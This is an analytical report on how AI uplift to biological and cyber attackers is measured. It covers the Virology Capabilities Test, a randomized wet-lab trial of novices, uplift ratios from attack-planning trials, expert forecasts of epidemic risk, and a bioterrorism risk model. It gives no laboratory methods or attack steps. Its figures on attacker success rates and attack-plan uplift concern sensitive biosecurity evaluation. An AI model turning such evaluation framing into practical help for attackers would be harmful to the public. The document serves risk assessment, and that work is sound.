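The written test was the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks about practical problems in virology laboratories. Each question comes with 4 to 10 statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects exactly the true ones. The chance of doing this by random guessing ranges from 1 in 16 to 1 in 1,024, so even good scores look low.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. They averaged 22.2%. In 2025, the test's developers found that the leading reasoning model, OpenAI's o3, outscored 94% of expert virologists, even within the experts' own specialities.

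Whether a model beats experts depends on the test. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that o3 scored above the human average of 40% on 350 virology troubleshooting questions, but below the median of 42% for 19 scientists with PhDs on 108 questions about errors in laboratory protocols. The protocol questions were open-ended, so the model had to find the problem itself, as a beginner in a laboratory would, instead of choosing from a list of statements.

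### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a trial that the research organisation Active Site ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They all received four hours of training in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models had no safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests).

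Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They were told what to achieve but not how to do it, and could try as often as they liked. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

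The preregistered primary endpoint was completing the middle three tasks, which represent the core of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Five people in the internet group and four in the model group completed all three. Readers can calculate the success rates for the individual tasks from the published differences and ratios.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
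| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Measuring liquids | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

The model group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The closest to significance was growing cells (P = 0.059), which the model group also completed about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference for growing cells was significant (79.7% against 62.5%). Hong and colleagues conclude that models improved performance on this task. That is plausible, but they tested several tasks without correcting for the number of comparisons,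 which weakens the evidence.

The model group also made more partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group than of the other group completed each step except the last one in assembling DNA. Models may therefore have helped people start the tasks and get further in them, even though they did not help more people finish within eight weeks.

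The results also show why pass rates on separate tasks can't simply be multiplied. Participants had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce the virus. If success at producing the virus had been independent of success at assembling DNA, about 2.2% of the internet group would have completed all three core tasks (0.118 × 0.184). The actual figure was 6.6%, because the same people tended to succeed at both.

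### How large an effect the trial could have missed

Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues later fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together. They estimate that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32. They chose this analysis after seeing the low success rates, so it is weaker evidence than a pre-registered result, although other versions of the Bayesian model gave similar pooled estimates.

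The main comparison depends on only nine completions, five of them in the internet group. The model group would have needed 13, or 17%, for a statistically significant result. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and forecasters in a companion study also expected a clear benefit from the models. At the internet group's actual rate of 6.6%, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

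The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect. With a fivefold increase, a third of the model group would have finished, and the trial would almost certainly have detected the difference. But it can't distinguish a moderate benefit from none. If the chance that an attack succeeds rose by a factor of 1.42 and nothing else changed, expected harm would rise by 42%. At the ends of the interval, it would fall by 26% or rise by 162%, a difference that might determine whether a government acts.

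The trial is also poor evidence about the models of 2026. Participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available to them about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. Later models may give fewer wrong answers, and people may have become better at using them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, adds that scaffolding can make a system more capable than the model alone. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier models.

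Active Site supplied the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and simplified some of the tasks, so the completion rates probably overstate what beginners could do on their own. The effect on uplift is harder to predict, because a model might help either more or less with the steps the trial left out than with the steps it tested.

### How a model can beat virologists and barely help beginners

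The VCT and the trial measure different things, so a model can score high on the VCT and have little or no effect in the trial. An expert writes each VCT question, choosing the relevant details and technical terms. A beginner whose experiment has failed may not know which details matter, and so may ask a question the model can't answer usefully.

Beginners using models can score lower than the models do alone, even when the whole task is on a computer. Zhang and colleagues gave beginners access to several models and compared their scores with those of models working alone. On a test of molecular biology, the best model alone scored 49%, while beginners with models scored 25%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, the figures were 61% and 42%. Many participants tried to check the models' answers, but a beginner may reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one.

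Active Site's participants had similar trouble assembling DNA. The models often gave them incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The model group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but asked for the right ones at about the same rate.

Laboratory work also requires manual skill, which can be easier to learn by watching someone. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the people using models lost confidence in them, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped.

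The models might have helped more if participants had used them better. About 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, even though a photograph can show a problem that a beginner can't describe. However, participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Hong and colleagues think that knowledge tests may overstate how much models help untrained people, and that their trial may understate how much models would help skilled users. Both could be true, and the trial can't distinguish between them.

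The success rate without a model also limits the possible uplift. Since 55% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, even a perfect model could have raised the rate by at most a factor of 1.8. Beginners in the study by Zhang and colleagues scored 5.1% on the VCT without models, which left room for a nearly twentyfold increase.

### Trials on computers, on paper and in a small laboratory

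Zhang and colleagues found much larger uplift than Hong and colleagues did. In the Zhang study, 57 participants worked on eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background answered the knowledge questions, alternating between using models and using only the internet. The other 47, who could program, did the coding and design tasks, each with either models or only the internet.

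Beginners with models scored 27.7% on the VCT, higher than both beginners without models and experts. On a related test about human pathogens, models raised beginners' scores from 10.4% to 41.3%, compared with 31.0% for experts. Zhang and colleagues report that models made beginners 4.16 times more accurate overall, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about three and a half.

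The exception was a long virology design task, on which the groups scored about the same, 53.4% with models and 58.2% without. Both groups had been given the published paper describing the method. Zhang and colleagues suspect this removed much of the models' advantage, since participants no longer had to find the paper. Participants had also not seen part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so the result is only suggestive. If their explanation is right, a test may show large uplift mainly because the right source is hard to find.

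These results are strong evidence that models helped beginners answer difficult questions in mid-2025. They are weaker evidence of how much models help beginners in general, because all the results on the knowledge questions came from ten people.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller pilot of hands-on work at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The researchers randomly divided ten employees with no laboratory experience into two groups and gave them a common three-day task with harmless bacteria. Three of the five with OpenAI's o1 and the internet finished at the first attempt, as did one of the five with only the internet. If the model had made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would still have happened about 26% of the time. Experts also helped participants who got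 stuck, which could have hidden some of the difference.

In Amazon's trial, people with little relevant training planned imaginary chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, 2026). One group used the model from the start, another used only public tools, and a third planned without the model and then revised their plans with it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

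By one measure, the instructions in some model-assisted plans were as good as an expert's in all four domains, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement over public tools only in the radiological domain. A developer who looked only at instruction quality would have warned of danger in all four. However, the trial measured how experts rated plans, and a better plan may not make an attack more likely to succeed.

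Anthropic has run and published several uplift trials, which Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) review in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. They report uplift as a ratio, the score of people with a model divided by the score of people without one.

| Task in Anthropic's trials | Model | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting plans to acquire biological weapons (first trial) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.1 |
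| Drafting plans to acquire biological weapons (later trial) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7 |
| | Claude Opus 4 | 2.5 |
| Reconstructing a virus | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.32 |
| | Claude Opus 4 | 1.82 |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.97 |

In each trial that compared models, the newer and larger ones had higher ratios, which is consistent with uplift increasing with capability. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a statistically significant ratio of 2.1 in one acquisition trial and a non-significant 1.5 in another, so differences between trials can be about as large as differences between models. The uplift in the acquisition trials still contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, according to Zhang and colleagues.

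Earlier trials found smaller effects. A 2024 study by RAND, a research institute, found a ratio of 0.94 for teams planning biological attacks, and OpenAI found a ratio of 1.15 in a trial with 100 participants that year. Neither result was statistically significant.

### People and models in cyberattacks

Trials with human participants are less developed in cybersecurity. Vaccaro and colleagues list one that Meta published in 2024, in which 62 volunteers from the company attempted a hacking challenge. Access to a model did not significantly increase the number who completed it.

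Two studies from 2026 looked at how people use newer models. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* observed participants using AI at an in-person capture-the-flag competition and compared human performance with that of autonomous AI agents. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* followed beginners learning to solve such challenges with AI agents, and reports that the agents made it easier to get started by structuring the work. An easier start could increase the number of attackers, but estimating uplift also requires a comparable group working without AI.

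Human trials may matter less for cyberattacks than for biology, because a model can carry out much of an attack itself. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* argues that people are still necessary because full automation remains difficult. That argument is weaker now that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have broken into AISI's Zero Energy network without human help. For attacks that a model can complete alone, its success rate is better evidence about $p$ than the results of a trial in which beginners may use the model badly. Trials remain useful for attacks that need human judgement or access.

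### Predicting uplift from test scores

A large trial can take months to plan and run, by which time developers may have released better models. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose predicting the uplift ratio $U$ from a model's scores on existing tests:

$$U \sim \beta_1 BM_1 + \beta_2 BM_2 + \dots + \beta_n BM_n$$

Here $BM_1$ to $BM_n$ are scores on $n$ tests, and each coefficient $\beta$ is the change in predicted uplift when its score rises by one point. Researchers would estimate the coefficients from past trials, then apply them to a new model's scores. They would run a new trial only as a spot check, or when the predicted uplift passed a limit set in advance. The equation also needs a constant term, because without one it would predict a ratio of 0 for a model that scores zero on every test, and that ratio should be about 1, meaning no effect.

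Fitting an equation that predicts uplift from test scores would take trials of many models on the same task, with similar participants and the same safeguards. The published data fall far short of this. Anthropic's virus trial covers three models, so an equation with two test scores and a constant would fit its results perfectly even if the scores had nothing to do with uplift. The Active Site trial doesn't add a usable data point, because participants could switch between models, so its result can't be matched to any single model's scores.

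Newer models tend to do better on every test, which makes it hard to tell which score predicts uplift. People also get better at using models, so the same scores could correspond to more uplift in a few years.

Even a good prediction would apply only to the harmless task in the trials. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones, but they give two different thresholds. In the main text they look for an $R^2$ above 0.25, meaning that uplift on one task explains more than a quarter of the variation in uplift on the other. In the appendix they accept a correlation of 0.25, which is an $R^2$ of only 0.06 and would be a weak basis for predicting uplift on a dangerous task that nobody can test.

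The number of participants may be the biggest obstacle. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest designing trials to detect the smallest effect of safety concern, and give a fivefold increase as an example. That threshold seems too high for estimating expected harm, which would double if the chance of success doubled. But detecting smaller effects requires much larger trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.4-fold increase from the 6.6% success rate in Active Site's internet group, a trial would need about 1,300 people per group, or about 9,000 for six models and a control group.

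Trials of easier tasks need fewer participants. About 155 people per group would be enough to detect a rise from 55% to 69%, the difference Active Site observed for growing cells. Researchers could realistically collect data on several models this way, but the resulting equation would predict only success at growing cells, which more than half of the beginners managed without a model.

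## Expert forecasts of harm if a test is passed

A trial can measure how many more beginners complete a harmless task with a model's help, but not how many more people would die in attacks as a result. Researchers instead use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from people who know the subject. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) treats elicitation as second best to a formula that calculates risk directly from a model's capabilities, but the links between the two are too complex to write such a formula.

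### Forecasts of an epidemic if models match virologists

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. Of the experts, 78% had doctorates and 59% said they knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology. According to TIME, the survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025.

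Participants estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They also estimated it for 13 scenarios in which AI reached some capability, such as a stated test result in the first quarter of 2026. The median expert estimate was 0.3% with no condition and 1.5% if models matched the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT. Some other capabilities raised the estimate by a similar amount, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

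Most participants thought that no model would match the virologists until after 2030, but in April 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 already did. FRI thinks models have probably also met another of the conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

TIME reported that recent AI developments could therefore have made human-caused pandemics five times more likely than a year earlier. The survey doesn't establish that. If $E$ is the epidemic, $C$ is the condition and $q$ is the chance a forecaster gives to $C$, the forecaster's estimates should satisfy

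$$P(E) = q\,P(E \mid C) + (1-q)\,P(E \mid \text{not } C)$$

If $P(E)$ is 0.3% and $P(E \mid C)$ is 1.5%, $q$ can be at most 20%, because the last term can't be negative. A consistent forecaster who gave both medians must therefore have thought the test result was unlikely by early 2026. If $q$ was 10%, the risk without the test result would be about 0.17%, a ninth of the risk with it.

Someone who imagines an unlikely test result also has to imagine what caused it. The natural explanation is that AI has advanced much faster than expected. Models would then be better at many other things too, and the 1.5% would include the risk from all of them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes this gap between conditional and causal questions as a known flaw in conditional forecasting. People who ask what the economy will do if a party wins an election usually want to know what the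 victory would cause, but a conditional forecast also reflects whatever made the party win. Similarly, a developer could raise a model's VCT score to the virologists' level by training it on the answers, without making anyone more dangerous.

The fivefold increase is also a ratio of two medians, which can differ greatly from the increase that the typical expert forecast. This example has three invented experts.

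| | Risk without the condition | Risk with the condition | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.1% | 1.5% | 15-fold |
| Expert B | 0.3% | 0.3% | none |
| Expert C | 2% | 2% | none |
| Median risk | 0.3% | 1.5% | 5-fold |

The median risk estimate rises fivefold even though two of the three experts think the test result makes no difference. A survey can rule out this effect only by reporting how much each expert's own estimate changed.

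The forecasts for different scenarios are also hard to reconcile. The median forecast of risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesize live influenza virus, and 1.5% if AI did well on a written test. Making a virus is much closer to causing an epidemic than answering questions about one. The difference between the medians may be noise, but even equal figures would mean that experts expected an AI that did well on the test to give people a very large gain in practical skill, unless they were thinking mainly of people who already had laboratory training. The Active Site trial later found no such gain among beginners with access to o3 and other models.

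Experts thought two measures together could remove most of the added risk in the influenza scenario. AI companies would keep the weights of their most capable models private and protect the models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), and the law would require companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. With both measures in place, the experts' median risk estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, which removes about nine-tenths of the increase over the baseline. Part of this reduction depends on DNA suppliers and governments, so a developer can't credit all of it to its own safeguards.

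### What forecasters expected from the laboratory trial

FRI's next survey could check one step of this reasoning against an experiment. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of the Active Site trial before they were known. The main question was what share of beginners in each group of the trial would complete all three core tasks.

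| Median forecast | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The 27% forecast was much too high, because four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true success rate of about 1% to 13%. The 12% forecast for the internet group was within the range compatible with that group's result, about 2% to 15%.

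Parry and colleagues conclude that superforecasters predicted the trial better than experts. Superforecasters were closer on both success rates, but virologists were closer on the ratio between the rates, which matters more for estimating what a model adds to expected harm. The trial was too small to show which group best predicted the models' effect, because the confidence interval for its ratio includes every forecast in the table. The panels were also small, and none of the differences between groups of forecasters was statistically significant. Still, superforecasters had the lowest medians and virologists the highest in over 75% of random resamples of the data.

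The forecasters also estimated the chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would cause at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Human-caused outbreaks included laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The median was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the trial's results, saw the other participants' forecasts and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2%. The change is small, and the original median is uncertain because the main text gives 0.3% for all 77 forecasters but a footnote implies 0.2%.

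The 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately lowered their median forecast from 0.18% to 0.10%. Their accuracy is only weak grounds for trusting them more than the rest, because Parry and colleagues chose them using 12 questions about a single trial, and answers to such questions are likely to be right or wrong together. Skill at predicting how beginners do in a laboratory also may not carry over to predicting epidemics.

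Forecasts of outbreak risk also moved much closer together, which Parry and colleagues interpret as growing consensus. The trial gave everyone a reason to revise in the same direction, but people who see each other's answers can also converge without becoming more accurate. The two effects can't be separated using the survey.

### How risk rises with laboratory success

The forecasters also estimated the risk of an outbreak if a repeat of the trial with newer models found much higher success rates. Their median estimate was 0.7% if 25% of the model group completed the core tasks and the internet group stayed at 5%, and 1.3% if the model group reached 50%. The table compares these forecasts with two simple rules.

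| Success in the trial | Median forecast of outbreak risk | Risk if proportional to success | Risk if 0.2% is fixed and the rest is proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Forecast risk is 2.3 times as high when success is five times as high, and 4.3 times as high when success is ten times as high. Both multiples are a little under half of what they would be if risk rose in proportion to success. Forecast risk grows roughly as success to the power of 0.5 over the fivefold increase and 0.6 over the tenfold increase.

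The last column fits the forecasts closely. It is the sum of 0.2 percentage points of risk unrelated to how well beginners do in the laboratory and 0.02 points for each percentage point of beginners' success. This is one reading of three rounded medians, and the forecasters did not state it, but it makes sense given the question because laboratory accidents, government weapons programmes and trained biologists could all cause a large outbreak without help for beginners. On this reading, the risk from beginners is proportional to their success, as the formula for expected harm implies, but it makes up a third of the total risk at 5% success and about five-sixths at 50%.

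Another explanation is that attacks are rare for reasons other than a lack of laboratory skill. The biosecurity practitioners Olvera interviewed in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* said that biological weapons are hard to aim, time and control, so people who want to cause harm usually choose something else. AI also makes the alternatives easier. These are good reasons to expect few attempts, but they don't by themselves explain why risk rises less than proportionally, because even with few attempts, expected harm is proportional to their chance of success.

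The 1.3% forecast is close to the 1.25% that the earlier panel gave if half of non-experts could synthesize influenza. The conditions differ because Active Site's core tasks fall short of making influenza, but most forecasters in the later survey thought that success at those tasks was strongly correlated with success at making influenza. The two panels therefore roughly agreed on how dangerous widespread laboratory skill would be.

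### Why the baseline stayed near 0.3%

The two panels disagreed about what a written test implies. Active Site approached FRI in August 2025, so the later forecasters gave their first estimates after o3 had matched the virologists. If they had shared the earlier experts' view of that result, their median for 2028 should have been near 1.5%. It was 0.3%, the same as the earlier panel's median before o3 did so. The trial's results can't explain the difference, because the forecasters had not yet seen them.

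The two surveys had different panels, whose members may have held different views. Superforecasters made up 39% of the later panel and 32% of the earlier one, but that is unlikely to explain much of the difference, because superforecasters and experts gave similar answers in the earlier survey. The later question was also broader, counting outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage as well as those that killed 100,000 people. All else equal, this should raise the probability, which makes the later survey's low figure more surprising.

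Some of the later forecasters may not have known that a model had met the condition, and others may have known but seen little reason for alarm. In the earlier survey, people imagined the test result together with whatever rapid progress they thought would produce it. By autumn 2025, forecasters could see the world after the result, including the stricter safeguards Anthropic had put on Claude Opus 4. The format may also have exaggerated the effect, because someone who gives a baseline and then considers 13 alarming scenarios may feel that each one should change the number.

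Most plausibly, people overestimated how much the test result would change their minds. This would make 1.5% a poor estimate of the risk once a model has passed. But the low baseline doesn't show that the risk stayed the same, because the later forecasters may have been wrong not to revise upwards. FRI told TIME that it planned to survey the earlier experts again to see whether they had raised their estimates as they said they would. Because these would be the same people, any change in their estimates couldn't be due to a change of panel.

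### Five estimates for one step of a cyberattack

Experts may find it easier to judge one step of an attack than the chance of a catastrophe. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour pilot workshop in which experts judged only one step of a criminal group's attack on a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. In that step, the group develops and deploys malware. The experts had to assume that the earlier steps had succeeded and that the group had full access to the model, so their estimates concern $p$ for a single step and leave out safeguards. The organisers told them that the group had a 25% chance of success without a model, a figure from professional forecasters in another study.

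The experts considered five tasks from Cybench in order of difficulty, measured by how long the fastest human team had taken. For each task, they estimated the group's chance of success if that was the hardest task the model could solve. Their estimates were therefore based on the hardest task solved rather than the share of tasks solved, although models that solve a hard Cybench task rarely fail the easier ones. Experts spent 7.5 minutes reading about each task and making an estimate, 5 minutes discussing it and 2.5 minutes revising their estimate.

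Murray and colleagues invited 20 experts and 11 accepted, but two could not attend and two left after an hour. The remaining seven answered every question, but the researchers excluded two for misinterpreting what was asked, so the results for the harder tasks come from five people. The published estimates for the step are 30–35% with the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. If nothing else about the attack changed, expected harm would be 1.2 to 1.4 times as high with the models of the time and 1.6 to 2.6 times as high with the more capable model.

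Those ranges conceal a split between the two groups in which the experts held their discussions.

| Fastest human time on the hardest task solved | Revised estimates, group A | Revised estimates, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

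For the hardest task, three experts gave estimates of 70% or more and two gave 38%. All five estimates are outside the published range of 40–65%. The average is 58%, more than 10 points from any of the estimates, so a risk model that used it would not reflect the view of any of the experts.

Group A argued that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve hard problems would help them a great deal. Group B replied, in effect, that Cybench tasks are isolated puzzles, that real malware development involves many connected problems, and that few people know how to use a model well. The same dispute arises over the VCT and laboratory work. More Cybench results won't resolve it, because the experts disagree about what the results mean. Murray and colleagues recommend measuring more directly how much models help people, for instance with uplift trials.

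The format may have widened the gap, since the estimates might have ended up closer together with everyone in one room. On the second-hardest task, for example, one member of group A moved from 40% to 55% after seeing colleagues' estimates of 55% and 60%. Some participants also felt pressure to raise their estimate with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. The question was also ambiguous, because it did not specify how well the company defended itself, or whether the model could solve the task every time or had done so only once.

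The best models now solve nearly all of Cybench's tasks, so they are close to the condition for the higher estimates. As with the VCT, models soon reached the hypothetical score, but a developer still can't tell from the forecast whether the true chance of success at this step is nearer 38% or 75%.

### Medians and losses above the line

A few careless or extreme answers can't distort a median, but a median also doesn't reflect how extreme the serious answers are. In the survey around the laboratory trial, a quarter of forecasters put the risk of a large outbreak at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times higher. If one of the 77 forecasters had answered 20% instead of 1%, the median would have stayed the same, while the mean would have risen by about 0.25 percentage points.

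If a government gives every forecaster equal weight, the combined probability is the mean of their probabilities. The published quartiles don't determine the mean, but they imply that it is at least about 0.33%. It could be several times that if some forecasters in the top quarter gave answers well above 1%. Reports of these surveys can blur the difference between the mean and the median. TIME, for example, attributed the 0.3% and 1.5% to the "average" respondent.

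The epidemic surveys asked about a single threshold, so even a correct probability would not show how large the losses would be. An increase from 0.3% to 1.5% adds 1,800 expected deaths a year if epidemics above the threshold kill 150,000 people on average, but 228,000 if they kill 19 million, the average under the fattest tail considered earlier. The forecasts give no reason to prefer either figure. They also leave out outbreaks that kill fewer than 100,000 people, except that the later survey could count an outbreak with far fewer deaths because of its economic damage.

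The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now forecasts catastrophic risks at different levels of severity, which gives more than one point on the exceedance curve. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses several AI models to produce these forecasts every week, along with conditional forecasts of how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. Automated forecasters can answer many more questions than a panel of people can, but Astral Codex Ten reports that when FRI tested AI forecasters about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

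### Checking the forecasts

Neither people nor models get much feedback on forecasts of catastrophes. If the true risk of a large epidemic is 0.3% a year, the chance of ten years without one is 97%. If it is 1.5%, the chance is still 86%. Ten years without an epidemic would therefore favour the lower figure by a factor of only 1.13. Even at the higher risk, it would take about 200 years to have a 95% chance of at least one.

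Comparing AI forecasters with human experts doesn't solve this problem. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that workshop participants found it promising that simulated experts can produce estimates highly correlated with those of human experts or with known outcomes. But the paper also says that calibration against real outcomes is unresolved, and that human experts disagree so much that their estimates are an uncertain standard. If an AI forecaster were trained to agree with either group in the Cybench workshop, its forecasts would reflect that group's view of what the tasks mean.

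Forecasts of intermediate results are easier to check, and in the two FRI surveys forecasters underestimated how soon models would pass a test but overestimated how much such models would help beginners. In one survey, most forecasters expected models to match virologists on the VCT at least five years later than they did. In the other, the median forecaster expected models of that standard to more than double beginners' success rate in a laboratory trial, but the rate didn't rise.

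A repeat of the trial could show within months whether forecasters have corrected the second error. After seeing the first results, the median forecaster in the survey by Parry and colleagues expected 7% of people with models to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. If 11% succeeded, the risk of an outbreak would be about 0.4% a year, based on a straight line that fits the forecasters' other answers. If 25% succeeded, the risk would be 0.7% by their own estimates.

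## Risk models that turn test results into expected losses

The forecasters in both surveys directly estimated the overall chance of an epidemic. A risk model breaks that estimate into separate ones, such as how many people could carry out an attack and how many would want to, and multiplies them. Readers can then see which numbers a test result changes and replace any they disagree with.

### Six numbers for an epidemic caused by a lone actor

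Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built a model of this kind for GovAI, a non-profit research organisation. It covers individuals and very small groups who make a virus to start an epidemic. States, larger groups and agents that don't spread between people would need separate models.

The model divides potential attackers into three groups by education. The yearly probability $P$ of an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people, and the expected deaths per year, are

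$$P = E\sum_g A_g\,L_g\,O_g\,R_g, \qquad \text{deaths} = P \times D$$

For each group $g$, $A$ is the number of people with enough education and money to make an attempt. $L$ is the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory, $O$ is the share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, and $R$ is the share who would try in a given year. $E$ is the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic, and $D$ is the number of deaths if it does. Righetti estimated the risk before any mitigation, so the formula has no factor for safeguards.

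The table gives his central estimates. Where there are two figures, the one on the right applies after AI has crossed two capability thresholds.

| | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people ($A$) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus ($L$) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would overcome practical obstacles ($O$) | 67% | 26% | 26% |
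| Would try in a given year, per million ($R$) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attempts by capable people per 1,000 years | 6.0 → 12.1 | 1.6 → 34.3 | 0.5 → 10.4 |

Without AI, the groups together make about eight capable attempts per 1,000 years, and biology PhDs account for three-quarters of them. Righetti puts $E$ at 20%, and multiplying the two gives a yearly epidemic probability of 0.16%, close to the 0.15% from his simulations.

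The evidence for these numbers varies widely in quality. $A$ comes mostly from American data on degrees and wealth, which Righetti scaled up to the world. For $L$, an earlier assessment by 12 experts gave 0–5% for novices and 55–75% for highly skilled people, while the median answers in the first FRI survey implied about 1% for graduates and 11% for PhDs. $R$ is the hardest to estimate because there have been few attempts. Righetti compared it with past plots and with other rare forms of violence, and his 90% interval for PhDs runs from 0.03 to 3 per million. For $E$, he relied heavily on private conversations with experts and left out details that might help an attacker, so readers can't fully check his estimate.

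Righetti's summary table describes $O$ as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but his calculations use it as the share who succeed. Anyone who follows the table's description will get the wrong answer, particularly for the scenarios with AI.

### What a trial result changes in the model

The laboratory threshold is met if a randomized trial finds that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can complete a laboratory protocol for influenza within three months. The planning threshold is met if judges appointed by the American national security community give an average score of 7 out of 9 to attack plans that graduates write with AI. In an earlier study, teams with only the internet scored 3.5.

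If AI crosses both thresholds, Righetti estimates that the yearly probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.05%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. He values the loss from the 12,000 extra deaths at about $100 billion, using $8.75 million per life.

Less than half of this increase comes directly from the trial result. Righetti also assumed that AI would double the laboratory success rate of PhDs and raise that of other people tenfold, and that this better chance of success would double the share of people without PhDs who try. The table adds these changes one at a time, using his central estimates.

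| Change | Yearly probability of an epidemic | Multiple of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16% | 1.0 |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% | 2.9 |
| PhDs and other people also succeed more often | 0.69% | 4.2 |
| More people without PhDs try | 1.14% | 7.0 |

The measured uplift alone would therefore multiply the risk by about three, not seven. In Righetti's simulations, raising only graduates' success rate to 10% likewise leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year. His other assumptions are reasonable, but a laboratory trial can't test whether more people would try because of AI. That assumption matters because the effects of more attempts and a higher success rate multiply. When simulated graduates succeed 10% of the time and try at a rate of one per million, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year, far more than with either change alone.

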